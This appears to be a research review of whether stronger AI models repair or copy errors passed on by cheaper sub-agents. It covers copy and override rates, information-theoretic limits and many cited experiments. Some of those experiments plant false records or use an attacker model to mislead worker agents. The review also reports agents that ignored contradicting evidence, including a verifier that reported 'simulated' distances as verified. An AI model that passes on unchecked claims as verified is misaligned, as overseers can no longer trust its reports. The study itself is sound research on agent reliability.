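# Whether stronger models repair errors inherited from weaker models in delegated pipelines

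## How a stronger model inherits a weaker model's error

In a delegated pipeline, one AI model's output becomes another model's input. Companies build such pipelines mostly to save money, by having a cheap model do the routine part of a job before a more capable, more expensive model takes over. Some of the cheap model's mistakes are passed on with its work. The stronger model sometimes fixes them, as people usually assume it will, but it sometimes copies them into the final result, even on problems it would have solved correctly on its own.

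The models in this report are language models, programs that take in text and generate more text, for example an answer, a summary or code. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) describes agents as "models using tools in loops". Software known as the harness runs the loop. It calls the model, carries out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or running a test, and calls the model again with the results until the job ends. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for part of the job. It gets a written brief and its own context window, the text a model can take in at once, so it normally doesn't see the conversation that led to its task.

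In each handover, a sender passes its work to a receiver, which reads it and continues the task. Here the sender is usually the weaker and cheaper model, and the receiver is usually the stronger one. Anything passed between them before the final answer is an intermediate output, such as a number, a summary, a draft, partial reasoning or a set of edited files. An inherited error is a mistake already present in what the receiver gets.

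### Four forms of delegation

In a familiar form of delegation used by coding products, a strong model plans the work, gives pieces of it to sub-agents and assembles the results. In the code editor Cursor, a built-in sub-agent called Explore searches the user's code and, according to Cursor's documentation page *Subagents*, "uses a faster model by default", partly because faster models cost less. The parent agent sees only Explore's final summary. OpenAI's *Subagents*, which covers the coding agent Codex, also recommends summaries over raw output because logs and exploration notes bury the useful information. The gap between models is smaller by default in Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Its equivalent sub-agent runs on the same model as the main conversation or, for many users of the top model, Fable, on the next one down, Opus. Anthropic leaves it to users to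 send such work to Haiku, its small model.

In the simpler draft-and-review setup, one model writes an answer, and another reads it alongside the relevant evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database's structure, and writes the final version. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose this two-step handoff for their experiments in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* because it is a common building block of longer chains. They point out that AFlow, a program that searches automatically for good multi-agent designs, selects it for several benchmarks.

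A strong model can also call a weak one as it would a calculator, for a single bounded operation such as classifying an email, summarising a page or pulling the date out of a contract. This is a tool or helper call, and it often returns one value with no record of how the helper produced it.

In escalation, a cheap model starts the task alone, gets into difficulty, and the user or the software switches to a stronger model partway through. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson et al., 2026) notes that Kiro, Codex and Claude Code all offer a command for this. By default, the stronger model receives the cheap model's entire record of reasoning and tool use, plus the files that model has already edited, so the stronger model may inherit mistakes it would never have made itself.

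### Why use the cheap model at all

Anthropic's current small model, Haiku 5.5, is a hundred times cheaper than Fable 5.1 and forty times cheaper than Opus 5.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. (A token is a chunk of text, about three quarters of an English word.) According to its product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a million tokens of input cost $0.10 at that prompt length, and a million tokens of output cost $0.50. The price rises fivefold on longer prompts. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Fable at $10 and $50 in October 2026, and Opus at $4 and $20. Speed is another reason to delegate to Haiku, which Anthropic markets as a sub-agent that Fable or Opus can hand subtasks to, many of them in parallel.

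The price gap between models matters more for agents, because an agent re-reads its whole context at every step. A hundred-step job requires a hundred prompts, each longer than the last, and all of them incur the highest price if the top model handles every step.

Gu and Lin measured how much money delegation saves on 50 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. Alone, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 tasks at $2.11 each. They then gave the searching, file reading and test running to a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) on local hardware. The pair also solved 29, and the bill for the strong model fell to $0.70 a task. With a 2-billion-parameter helper, small enough for a laptop, the strong model solved 30 at $0.71 a task, although the helper alone had solved none of the 30 DeepSWE tasks Gu and Lin tried it on. A short instruction told the strong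 model to do the main coding itself. Without that instruction, the pairing with the 2-billion-parameter model solved only 22.

This is good evidence that delegating to a weak model need not reduce accuracy, but much weaker evidence that strong models repair weak models' errors. In Gu and Lin's system, the strong model reads every report before anything uses it and decides "whether to believe what comes back". But it could read a report without checking it, and we can't tell from a count of solved tasks how many reports were wrong or what happened to them. The small models may rarely have erred on such narrow jobs, or a failing test may have exposed their errors later, or the strong model may have caught them. Only the last explanation would support the usual assumption that strong models repair the errors they inherit.

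### One invoice, two cases

For example, a weaker model has to add the invoice amounts 1,240, 385 and 2,160, and a stronger model has to add 8% tax to the total. The correct sum is 3,785, but the weaker model swaps two digits and reports 3,875. The stronger model correctly multiplies that figure by 1.08 and returns 4,185.00, but the customer owes only 4,087.80.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of error "signal corruption", meaning that a wrong intermediate result enters the chain and later steps treat it as true. They audited 824 execution logs of multi-agent systems, message by message, and signal corruption made up 36.8% of the handoff errors, the largest share of their four types. The other three were missing information, names that no longer refer to the same thing, and tasks given to a model unsuited to them. The breakdown doesn't show how often a receiver corrected a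 corrupted value.

The receiver can correct the 3,875 only if it has the amounts that were added. In case A it sees only the total. Nothing about 3,875 looks odd, and however good the receiver is at arithmetic, it can't work out from that number alone that the total should be 3,785. It could ask for the amounts or warn that it hasn't verified the total. In case B it also sees the three amounts, so it can find the mistake by adding them.

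Real systems often fall between these cases. A parent that receives only a summary from its sub-agent is in case A by default. If the amounts are in a file the parent can open, it can move to case B by reading the file, but this spends some of the money that delegation was supposed to save. In a draft-and-review pipeline, a reviewer that receives the evidence with the draft is in case B from the start.

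In case B several things can happen, and the differences between them matter later:

| What the receiver does with 3,875 | Final result | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it without adding the amounts | 4,185.00 | no | no |
| Notices the mismatch but keeps 3,875 | 4,185.00 | yes | no |
| Rejects it, recomputes, gets 3,775 | 4,077.00 | yes | no |
| Rejects it, recomputes, gets 3,785 | 4,087.80 | yes | yes |

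Detection means the receiver notices that an intermediate output is wrong. Repair means it replaces the inherited error with the correct value, so that the final result is right. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) divides the possibilities in nearly the same way. It calls copying "inherit-propagate" and repair "detect-correct". Its "detect-miscorrect" corresponds to the 3,775 row, where the receiver replaces one wrong value with another. However, the paper counts a detection only when the receiver's answer differs from the one it received, so it would record no detection for a receiver that mentions the mismatch but keeps 3,875.

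The copy rate, one of two rates that describe the failures, is the share of wrong intermediate outputs that the receiver adopts in its own result. The first two rows of the table count towards it.

An item is solvable alone if the receiver answers it correctly without seeing the sender's output. The override rate is the share of these items that the receiver gets wrong once it sees that output. This definition follows the design of Gong and colleagues, who let the receiver try each item three times with the evidence but no message, and count the item as solvable alone if at least two tries succeed. In case A, no items are solvable alone, so the override rate would not include any of the receiver's errors even if it copied every wrong total it got.

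Even in case B, the two rates can differ widely for the same behaviour. Suppose a receiver would get 100 invoices right by itself, the sender gets 10 of the totals wrong, and the receiver copies 6 of those errors and keeps every correct total. The copy rate is 60%, but the override rate is only 6% because it divides by all 100 invoices, including the 90 that had no error to copy. A low override rate may therefore mean that the receiver is careful or just that the sender seldom errs.

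### The final error rate

With four quantities one can work out how often the whole pipeline goes wrong. Let e be the sender's error rate and c the copy rate. Let f be the receiver's error rate when it rejects a wrong value and recomputes, and b the rate at which it spoils a value that was correct. Then

final error = e[c + (1 − c)f] + (1 − e)b

The first term covers the sender's mistakes that the receiver either copies or rejects but fails to correct. The second covers correct values that the receiver makes wrong. The formula assumes that copying a wrong value always makes the final result wrong, which is true for invoices but less reliably so for software.

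If 1,000 invoices go through the pipeline with e = 0.10, c = 0.6, f = 0.10 and b = 0.01, the sender gets 100 totals wrong. The receiver copies 60 of them and rejects the other 40, but replaces 4 of those with new wrong totals. It also changes 9 of the 900 correct totals to wrong ones. The final output has 73 wrong invoices, an error rate of 7.3%, which is a small improvement on the sender's 10%.

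If the receiver becomes five times better at recomputing, so that f falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and nothing else changes, the final error drops to about 7.0%. Even a receiver that never made a recomputation error would only lower it to 6.9%, because the 60 copied totals are never recomputed. Halving the copy rate to 0.3 instead, with f still at 0.10, lowers the final error to 4.6%.

These inputs are illustrative, but the general point holds for other values within limits. A small change in c moves the final error by e(1 − f) times that change, and a small change in f moves it by e(1 − c) times that change. The copy rate therefore has the larger effect whenever c is larger than f, meaning the receiver copies wrong values more often than it gets its own recomputations wrong. That seems likely for a strong receiver on an easy task, but it may not hold on hard problems. With f at 0.7, halving the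 copy rate from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the final error only from 9.7% to 8.8%, because most of the values that the receiver newly rejects come out wrong again. And f is probably higher than the receiver's ordinary error rate, because the items the sender got wrong will tend to be the harder ones.

Distrust also has a drawback. Suppose a receiver halves its copy rate by distrusting everything, but this raises b from 0.01 to 0.04. The final error is then still 7.3%.

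### The argument that a stronger model will fix it

Nilayam and colleagues describe an implicit assumption behind multi-stage pipelines, that later models independently verify the work of earlier ones. For a strong receiver and a weak sender, the argument for this assumption requires four premises.

1. The correct value is recoverable. The receiver must hold, or be able to fetch, enough to work it out, as in case B. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) has a name for this in its title.
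2. The receiver checks. Having the three amounts in view does nothing unless the receiver adds them, and a model whose instructions are to apply the tax has no obvious reason to.
3. It acts on what it finds. Gong and colleagues give an example of a receiver that cites the correct evidence and adopts the sender's wrong answer anyway.
4. Greater capability makes each of these steps likelier.

Each of the first three depends on the one before it, so moderate failure rates compound. If the correct value were recoverable for 80% of inherited errors, the receiver checked 80% of those, and it acted on 80% of what its checks found, only about half of the errors would reach recomputation.

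People who expect the problem to fade rely on the fourth premise, which is less obvious than it sounds. Capability here means how well a model does a task unaided. It directly affects f, because a better model makes fewer mistakes when it redoes a sum. It doesn't directly affect c, which depends on whether the model redoes the sum at all, and in case A the model has almost nothing to work with. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) describes a similar split. The stronger models in its tests coped with an outdated conclusion when a corrected note accompanied it, but every model tested followed the outdated conclusion when there was no such note. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that commercial coding agents with a strong orchestrator and a cheaper sub-agent erred at a rate near the weaker model's. Greater capability might still lower the copy rate indirectly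 if better models are also more inclined to check, but that inclination has to be measured separately from unaided performance.

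## When the correct value can still be recovered

The first premise, that the correct value is recoverable, holds for the invoice in case B, where the receiver sees the three amounts, but not in case A, where it sees only the total of 3,875. If the receiver has another fact that conflicts with the total, it can detect the error and sometimes repair it. Suppose the file contains an email in which the customer mentions a bill of "a bit under 3,800 before tax". The receiver can tell that 3,875 is probably wrong, but not what should replace it. If the email instead gave the tax as 302.80, the receiver could divide that by 0.08 and get 3,785 without seeing the amounts.

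### What a receiver can get out of a message

The limit in case A follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It concerns mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let Y be the correct total, C the three amounts, M the total that the sender reports and Ŷ the receiver's answer. In case A these form a chain, Y → C → M → Ŷ, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate neighbour. For any such chain,

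I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

A step can preserve or lose information about the correct total, but can't add any. The receiver's capability affects only the last step, from M to Ŷ, so this limit is the same for every receiver. *Channel Coding Converse* (Venkataramanan, 2015) illustrates the same limit in engineering with an estimator that has only the noisy version of a signal to work from.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to messages between AI agents and derives a bound on errors. If Pₑ(X) is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve from X alone, then Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M), where C is the full context and M is the message. This holds because a model with the full context could write the same message itself and then apply any method that works on the message, so it never has to do worse.

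In case A, copying is usually the best method, so a high copy rate doesn't indicate carelessness. If the sender is right nine times out of ten and the receiver knows nothing else about the invoice, 3,875 is the most likely total, and any other guess will do worse on average. Even if the receiver knew that the sender had swapped two neighbouring digits, it would have three candidates, 8,375, 3,785 and 3,857, and little reason to prefer one. In the earlier formula, f is close to 1 because a receiver that rejects the wrong total has no way to compute the right one. The final error is then about e + (1 − e)b, whatever the copy rate, and can't fall below the sender's error rate e.

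In case B the receiver has both C and M, and the amounts fully determine the total. The wrong message removes no information, since I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;C), and a receiver could ignore it. But the theorem covers only what information is available, not whether a model uses it. Tran and Kiela make the related point that a model that handles a long or cluttered context badly is in effect working from a degraded copy of C, which is not guaranteed to be better than a good summary.

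### When a better receiver doesn't help

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) expresses a planning model's error rate as V(H) + e(H), where H is everything the model has received. V(H) is the lowest error rate that this information allows, and e(H) is the extra error from using it badly. A more capable model or a longer review can reduce e(H), but only new information can lower V(H).

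One experiment used eight small scheduling problems. Specialist agents read records of the providers available for each appointment and sent short reports to a planner. The planner saw only the reports and got 5 of the 8 schedules right. A reviewer with the same reports also got 5 right. A reviewer that could open the records got all 8 right and opened 2.25 records on average.

The sample was only eight problems, but Ao and colleagues also calculated the best achievable result by listing every state of the records consistent with the reports. The planner and the report-only reviewer had already made the best possible choice each time. The remaining chance of error averaged 0.454, and no model could have lowered it without opening a record. The reports in this experiment were incomplete rather than false, so the reviewer had to fill in missing information, but the same limit applies to correcting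 errors.

A report can be accurate and still useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents checking a customer's order. One knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If each reports only the probability that the right type arrived, both truthfully report 50% whatever they have seen. They can settle the question by telling each other the connector types. In 60 test cases that combined checks of this kind, an exact formula for pooling the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers with each of three models, while a model that read the underlying specifications got all 60 right.

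More reasoning helped when the input contained the needed information. In another test, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had to look up one entry in a complete but compressed table of 1,024 entries. It succeeded in 22 of 25 trials, and in all 25 when Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as much reasoning.

In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a small model summarises long documents and a large model answers questions from the summary. They measured the effect of enlarging each model separately. On LongHealth, a set of synthetic patient records, enlarging the summarising model from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by at most 12%. These models are old, and size is only a proxy for capability,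 but the pattern is the one expected from the inequality.

In 36.3% of the summariser's errors, the summary contained a wrong answer. In the rest, it left out the answer or something needed to reach it. A large model might notice such a gap, whereas a wrong answer in a summary can look just like a right one. But summarisers did not always do harm. The best ones, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o working without a summariser by 4 percentage points, the kind of exception Tran and Kiela allow for.

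### Passing a wrong name down a chain

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested how well facts survive when a message is handed off several times. Each message was a brief for a job, such as a software migration, and contained twelve invented facts, such as the owner's name and the deadline. A model rewrote the brief six times, each time seeing only the previous version. Zeng compared five formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact exact, JSON (a common format for structured data), three-part statements of subject, relation and object, and a plain list of labelled values. A strong model then answered twelve questions from the final version.

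With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the strong relay, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six rewrites in every format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 61.2% to 81.7% survived, depending on the format. The two relays differ in more than size, so size alone may not explain the gap.

Zeng then tested what happens to an error. After the third rewrite, a program replaced the owner's name with a plausible name that appeared nowhere in the brief. The altered and unaltered versions each went through three more rewrites. The wrong name survived about as often as the right one, lasting to the end in 83% to 100% of altered chains, depending on the format, compared with 86% to 100% for the right name in unaltered chains. There was no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

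This finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Zeng replaced the name only in chains that used the weak relay. Nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so every chain was in case A for that fact and no model could have restored it, as Zeng acknowledges. The strong relay lost so little information that it would probably have passed on the wrong name even more reliably, but that is a guess. The experiment doesn't show what happens to an error that a model could catch, such as a wrong name next to the owner's email address. At each step, the model was told to pass on the complete brief, not to check it.

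Zeng's briefs were complete from the start. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied handoffs in which the sender does not yet fully understand the task. Liu built 56 small game-like worlds with hidden rules and compared one agent that played eight rounds with its full history against a chain of eight agents that played one round each, with each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, even though the complete rules of every world could fit in a single note.

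Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Stronger models also lost information, but in harder worlds, because each model lost the most on rules near the limit of what it could work out.

### Evidence that contradicts the error

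A receiver often has more information than the message itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

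These figures show that many errors are detectable in principle, but not how often agents overlook a contradiction. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any run in which an agent noticed the problem and fixed it. Many of the errors were also the agent's own rather than inherited from a weaker model. A language model did the annotation, with no measure of how far human readers would agree.

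A contradiction can be enough for a model to recover the correct value, as it was for the stronger models in *The Delegation Danger Band* when they received a corrected note along with the outdated one. The contradiction can also come from the receiver's own memory. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked for facts such as the publication years of books. They compared a model that searched the web itself with one that had to send a second copy of itself to search and saw only the copy's answers.

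| Setup | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on facts newer than the training data |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Model searches for itself | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Model must delegate the search | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation did not lower scores on older facts, where the models could often answer from memory, but it lowered them by about 9 points on newer facts, where the models had almost nothing to compare the sub-agent's answer with. Memory may have helped the orchestrators catch the sub-agents' errors on older facts. However, the orchestrators also wrote worse questions about unfamiliar subjects. One mistook the new novel *The Calamity Club* for a film and told its sub-agent to find the film's release year. The averages don't separate these two explanations. The orchestrator and sub-agent were also the same model, so the results don't show whether a stronger model corrects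 a weaker one's errors.

Faulty recall can also lead an orchestrator to reject a correct answer. One sub-agent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator judged this wrong because it recalled the year as 2022. In the formula, b stands for this kind of error.

### A strong orchestrator behind a weaker reader

Wang and Mannby ran the experiments closest to the commercial setup, in which a cheap sub-agent reads files for a strong orchestrator. They put false records among genuine files and asked 180 questions about invented facts. The genuine record stayed in place, so a careful reader could still find the right answer. In one setup in Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5. It gave the false answer to 1 question when it read the files itself, to 75 when it relied on a sub-agent running the weaker Haiku 4.5, and to none when the sub-agent was a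 second Opus 5.

The damage here therefore came from using a weaker reader, not from delegation itself. The pair still did better than Haiku alone, which was misled by the false records on 136 questions. It's hard to say how much of that improvement came from Opus, because an orchestrator writes its own brief and tends to ask for a summary of the files, whereas Haiku alone had to choose between two answers.

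The false records contained warning signs. Opus pointed these out in all 180 trials where it opened the files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned them in only 96 of 180. In the 84 trials where the report left them out, Opus was in something close to case A, and it gave the false answer 54 times. It also gave the false answer in 21 of the 96 trials where the report included them. Lost information can't explain those 21 errors, because the report gave Opus grounds to doubt the false record.

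The figures of 54 and 21 don't come from a controlled comparison, because the contents of Haiku's reports were not randomised. With a different kind of false record, Haiku's reports kept the warning signs even less often, in 55 of 180 trials. Errors occurred in 16 of the 125 trials without the warning signs and 4 of the 55 with them, which is not a significant difference.

Wang and Mannby suggest that a model that delegates can still check the records but has no particular reason to look beyond the finished report it receives. A model that searches the files itself is likely to come across the genuine record and can compare it with the false one. In the main setup, Opus averaged 6.3 turns of tool use when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The false records also did not mislead the system in a code repository, where a single text search is enough to check a claim.

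Wang and Mannby call this a hypothesis, and the turn counts can't establish it. Delegating reduces the number of turns but also changes what the orchestrator sees, and either could cause the errors. If Haiku does the reading, Opus needs fewer turns whether or not it skips a check. A proper test, which they have not run, would keep the delegation the same, force or forbid one look at the genuine record, and see whether the errors change. The Claude Code result is also hard to interpret because they enforced delegation by removing Opus's file tools. Opus couldn't open the genuine record itself and could only send a sub-agent back to look, so it had lost some of its ability to check as well as the occasion to do so.

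A separate simulation better isolates the effect of access to the source text. Five strong models, including Opus 5, each wrote a final answer from a worker model's report after an attacker model had tried to mislead the worker. Without the source, the strong models' answers were wrong in 94.7% to 98.0% of trials. When Wang and Mannby supplied the source along with the report, the same five models made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were wrong as often as before. This was an easy version of case B, with a short passage and only two possible answers. A model that has to search a long file or redo a harder calculation may do much worse.

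## Copying a wrong answer the receiver could have got right

The five strong models Wang and Mannby tested ignored a misleading report every time they also had the source text. On some tasks, though, receivers have all the evidence and answer correctly without a draft, but give the sender's wrong answer after seeing one. Missing information can't explain such an error, so the cause must lie in how the receiver uses the message.

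### Why an extra message shouldn't hurt

An ideal decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free information before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof in 1967, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds a version of it in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. For a receiver in case B, let h be the correct answer, m the sender's message and a the receiver's answer, with u(a,h) equal to 1 if a is right and 0 if not. The probabilities P already take the receiver's own evidence into account. Then

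Σₘ maxₐ Σₕ P(h,m) u(a,h) ≥ maxₐ Σₘ Σₕ P(h,m) u(a,h)

The left side is the chance that a receiver is right if it picks the best answer for each possible message. The right side is the chance that it is right if it must choose one answer without seeing the message. The left side can't be smaller, because a receiver that reads the message can still give that same answer every time.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bettor who can hear a tipster's forecast before deciding whether to back a horse. Listening can't lower the bettor's expected winnings, even if the tipster is hopeless, because the bettor can ignore the tip. But the bettor has to judge the tipster's reliability and weigh the tip accordingly. Someone who takes every tip at face value can end up worse off.

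The guarantee also covers only the average, so a single message can mislead even an ideal receiver. Suppose a receiver gets 80% of items right alone and knows that the sender gets 90% right, with independent errors. When they disagree, the sender is more likely to be right, so the receiver's best policy is to adopt the sender's answer. Over 1,000 items, the receiver loses 80 of the 800 answers it had right and corrects 180 it had wrong. Its override rate is 10%, even though it followed the best policy. If the sender were right only half the time, the receiver should always keep its own answer, and its override rate should be zero. An override rate therefore means little without the sender's accuracy and the number of wrong answers the messages corrected.

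### Hidden, shown and reversed messages

Gong and colleagues gave 750 items from five benchmarks to five receivers. BIRD tests writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and LBMusique test answering questions by combining facts from several passages. The main sender was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The receivers were GPT-4o-mini itself and the newer DeepSeek-v3.2, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus. With each item, the receiver got high-quality evidence, such as the full database structure or the relevant passages. It also got either the sender's message as written, a version that another model had rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion, or a placeholder that hid the message.

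When shown the sender's message, the receivers incorrectly answered 297 of the 2,667 items they could solve alone (11.1%). Kimi had the highest error rate on these items, with 24 of 75 wrong on BIRD (32%), and GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, with 1 of 67 wrong on 2WikiMultihopQA. Gong and colleagues audited 82 such errors on HotpotQA and LBMusique, and in 77 of them (94%) the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the sender.

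Most answers survived, and the messages also rescued items that the receivers would have got wrong. These are the totals for the four benchmarks other than DROP:

| Receiver | Solvable alone | Lost after seeing the message | Not solvable alone | Rescued by the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 361 | 43 (12%) | 269 | 74 (28%) |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 388 | 50 (13%) | 242 | 72 (30%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 455 | 76 (17%) | 175 | 27 (15%) |
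| GLM-5 | 483 | 54 (11%) | 147 | 12 (8%) |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 497 | 51 (10%) | 133 | 17 (13%) |

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek gained more correct answers than they lost. The other three, which solved the most items alone, lost 181 and gained 56. On DROP, the messages helped every receiver except Qwen, which scored 1.7 points lower with them.

Even an ideal receiver would have some of these losses. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the sender was right 87% of the time, more often than any receiver working alone, so deferring to it was sensible. But on HotpotQA, the sender was right on half the questions, while the receivers alone were right on 80% to 90%. The better policy there was for receivers to keep their own answers whenever they disagreed with the sender. With the sender's messages, the five receivers in total got 83 questions wrong that they had answered correctly alone, and 24 right that they had answered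 incorrectly alone.

However, the receivers had no record of the sender's accuracy. The theorem averages over the receiver's own beliefs, so an otherwise ideal receiver that overestimated the sender could also have lost accuracy on HotpotQA. We can't tell from the results whether the models were unable to ignore a bad draft or expected the drafts to be better than they were.

The rewritten messages show that the receivers followed the sender's conclusion. On HotpotQA questions the sender got right, GPT-4o-mini scored 91 with no message, 96 with the original message and 57 with a version arguing for a wrong answer. On questions the sender got wrong, GPT-4o-mini scored 57 with no message, 37 with the original and 67 with a corrected version. Scores moved in the same directions in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark that Gong and colleagues tested this way.

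With no message, the receiver scored 91 on the questions the sender got right and 57 on those the sender got wrong. This also supports the earlier guess about f, the receiver's error rate when it redoes the work. The gap is probably larger than usual because the sender and receiver were the same model.

A rewritten message contains new arguments as well as a new answer, and the arguments alone might have persuaded the receiver. In a stricter test, an editing model took correct messages and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. On LBMusique, GPT-4o-mini then lost 12 of 48 items and DeepSeek lost 13 of 51, but Kimi lost only 3 of 49. On BIRD, which tests database queries, the three receivers together lost 1 of 113. So on LBMusique, a wrong answer can sway some receivers even when the reasoning above it supports a different one.

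### The rate when the message is wrong

The 11.1% is an override rate, not a copy rate, so its denominator includes items on which the sender was right. The sender was wrong on 300 of the 750 items (40%), and 90% of the losses that Gong and colleagues could check followed a wrong message. If the solvable items were spread evenly across right and wrong messages, the receivers would have lost about a quarter of those that came with a wrong message. The true share is probably higher, because receivers solve fewer of the items that the sender gets wrong.

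A separate HotpotQA experiment measured this rate directly, using only items that the receiver had right and the sender had wrong. GPT-4o-mini lost 17 of 64 (27%), DeepSeek 10 of 64 (16%) and Kimi 3 of 70 (4%). Kimi's figure is surprisingly low, since it lost 19 HotpotQA items in the main experiment. The two experiments used differently worded prompts, and the rate may be sensitive to such details. GPT-4o-mini's rate was far higher on BIRD, where it could solve only 17 of the 92 items that came with a wrong draft and lost 11 of those 17 (65%).

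Gong and colleagues also give figures for the copy rate itself, over all wrong messages, with GPT-4o-mini as receiver:

| Benchmark | Wrong messages | Receiver gave the same wrong answer | Receiver gave it despite being able to solve the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 92 | 93% | 9% |
| LBMusique | 70 | 71% | 6% |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 61% | 23% |
| DROP | 22 | 95% | 9% |

These high copy rates overstate copying. GPT-4o-mini was reading its own drafts, and on a question it can't answer, it may well make the same mistake twice without being influenced by the draft. The last column is better evidence of copying because it covers questions the receiver had answered correctly without the draft. It also shows that most of the wrong answers in the previous column were on questions this receiver would have got wrong anyway.

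### Other explanations for the losses

One possibility is that models defer to a teammate. Gong and colleagues tested this in the HotpotQA experiment just described by presenting the same wrong drafts under different labels. In one version they kept the teammate label and added an instruction that the evidence takes precedence over the draft. The table shows how many correct answers each receiver lost:

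| Receiver (items) | No message | From a teammate | From an unverified tool | No label | Teammate, but evidence takes precedence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (64) | 1 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 (64) | 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (70) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

No difference between the four versions with a message was statistically significant. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the data mostly rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Kimi lost too few items for a firm conclusion.

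Labels do matter in other settings. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed small models the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers disagreed, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers, and 20.6% if one peer had a title such as "team leader". In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani found that models followed a unanimous wrong majority in 16.7% of trials when it came from their own group, and in 7.6% when it came from another group. The form of delivery can matter too. Wang and Mannby found that an orchestrator adopted a false report in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but in only 18 of 39 when the same report arrived as a message from a peer. The HotpotQA result rules out the teammate label as the main cause there, but it doesn't show that models treat all sources alike.

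Gong and colleagues had receivers write down their own answers before seeing the draft. On four benchmarks, this did not protect the receivers from wrong messages, which is evidence against the idea that they copy a draft because they see it before answering for themselves.

Reviewing a question a second time could also change answers at random, so Gong and colleagues gave the receiver the same two-step review with and without the sender's message. Among the HotpotQA questions that the sender got wrong, GPT-4o-mini answered 34 correctly only without the message and 5 correctly only with it. The counts were 9 and 0 for DeepSeek, and 4 and 0 for Kimi, whose counts are too small to rule out chance.

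Automatic scoring might mark a correct answer wrong because the message changed the answer's format. More lenient scoring of yes/no answers reduced the losses but did not remove them. In the labelling experiment, the receivers lost 51 items across two benchmarks under the teammate label. None of these was a yes/no question, and in 45 of them the receivers repeated the sender's wrong answer word for word.

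Any extra text might distract a model. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models did worse on competition mathematics problems after seeing several wrong solutions than on a fresh attempt. But solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16 points. Distraction may well contribute to the losses in other experiments, though it can't explain why a receiver gives the sender's particular answer or why correcting the message's conclusion helps.

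In the same experiments, between 37% and 51% of the models' wrong answers matched one of the wrong solutions even when the models had never seen those solutions. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a match doesn't prove copying. This is less of a problem for items that the receiver can solve alone. In the labelling experiment, GPT-4o-mini missed only 1 of its 64 items without a message but 17 with one, so coincidence can't account for those 17 errors.

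### What step-by-step reasoning changed

Making the receiver reason in writing before it answers did not consistently lower the override rate. On HotpotQA, the rate changed by no more than 2 points for three of the four models that Gong and colleagues tested. For the fourth, GPT-5.4, it rose from 15% to 32%, but the increase was not statistically significant. On LBMusique, Kimi's rate fell from 91% to 45% on the 11 items that allow a direct comparison, while GPT-4o-mini got all 9 of its items wrong with or without written reasoning.

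Reasoning worked much better against errors the experimenters had planted. DeepSeek's override rate on HotpotQA fell from 45% to 9% for planted errors, and Kimi's fell from 15% to 1%. A model's natural mistakes are probably more plausible, since they often come from a tempting misreading of the same evidence. If so, a test with only planted errors will make a receiver look safer than it is.

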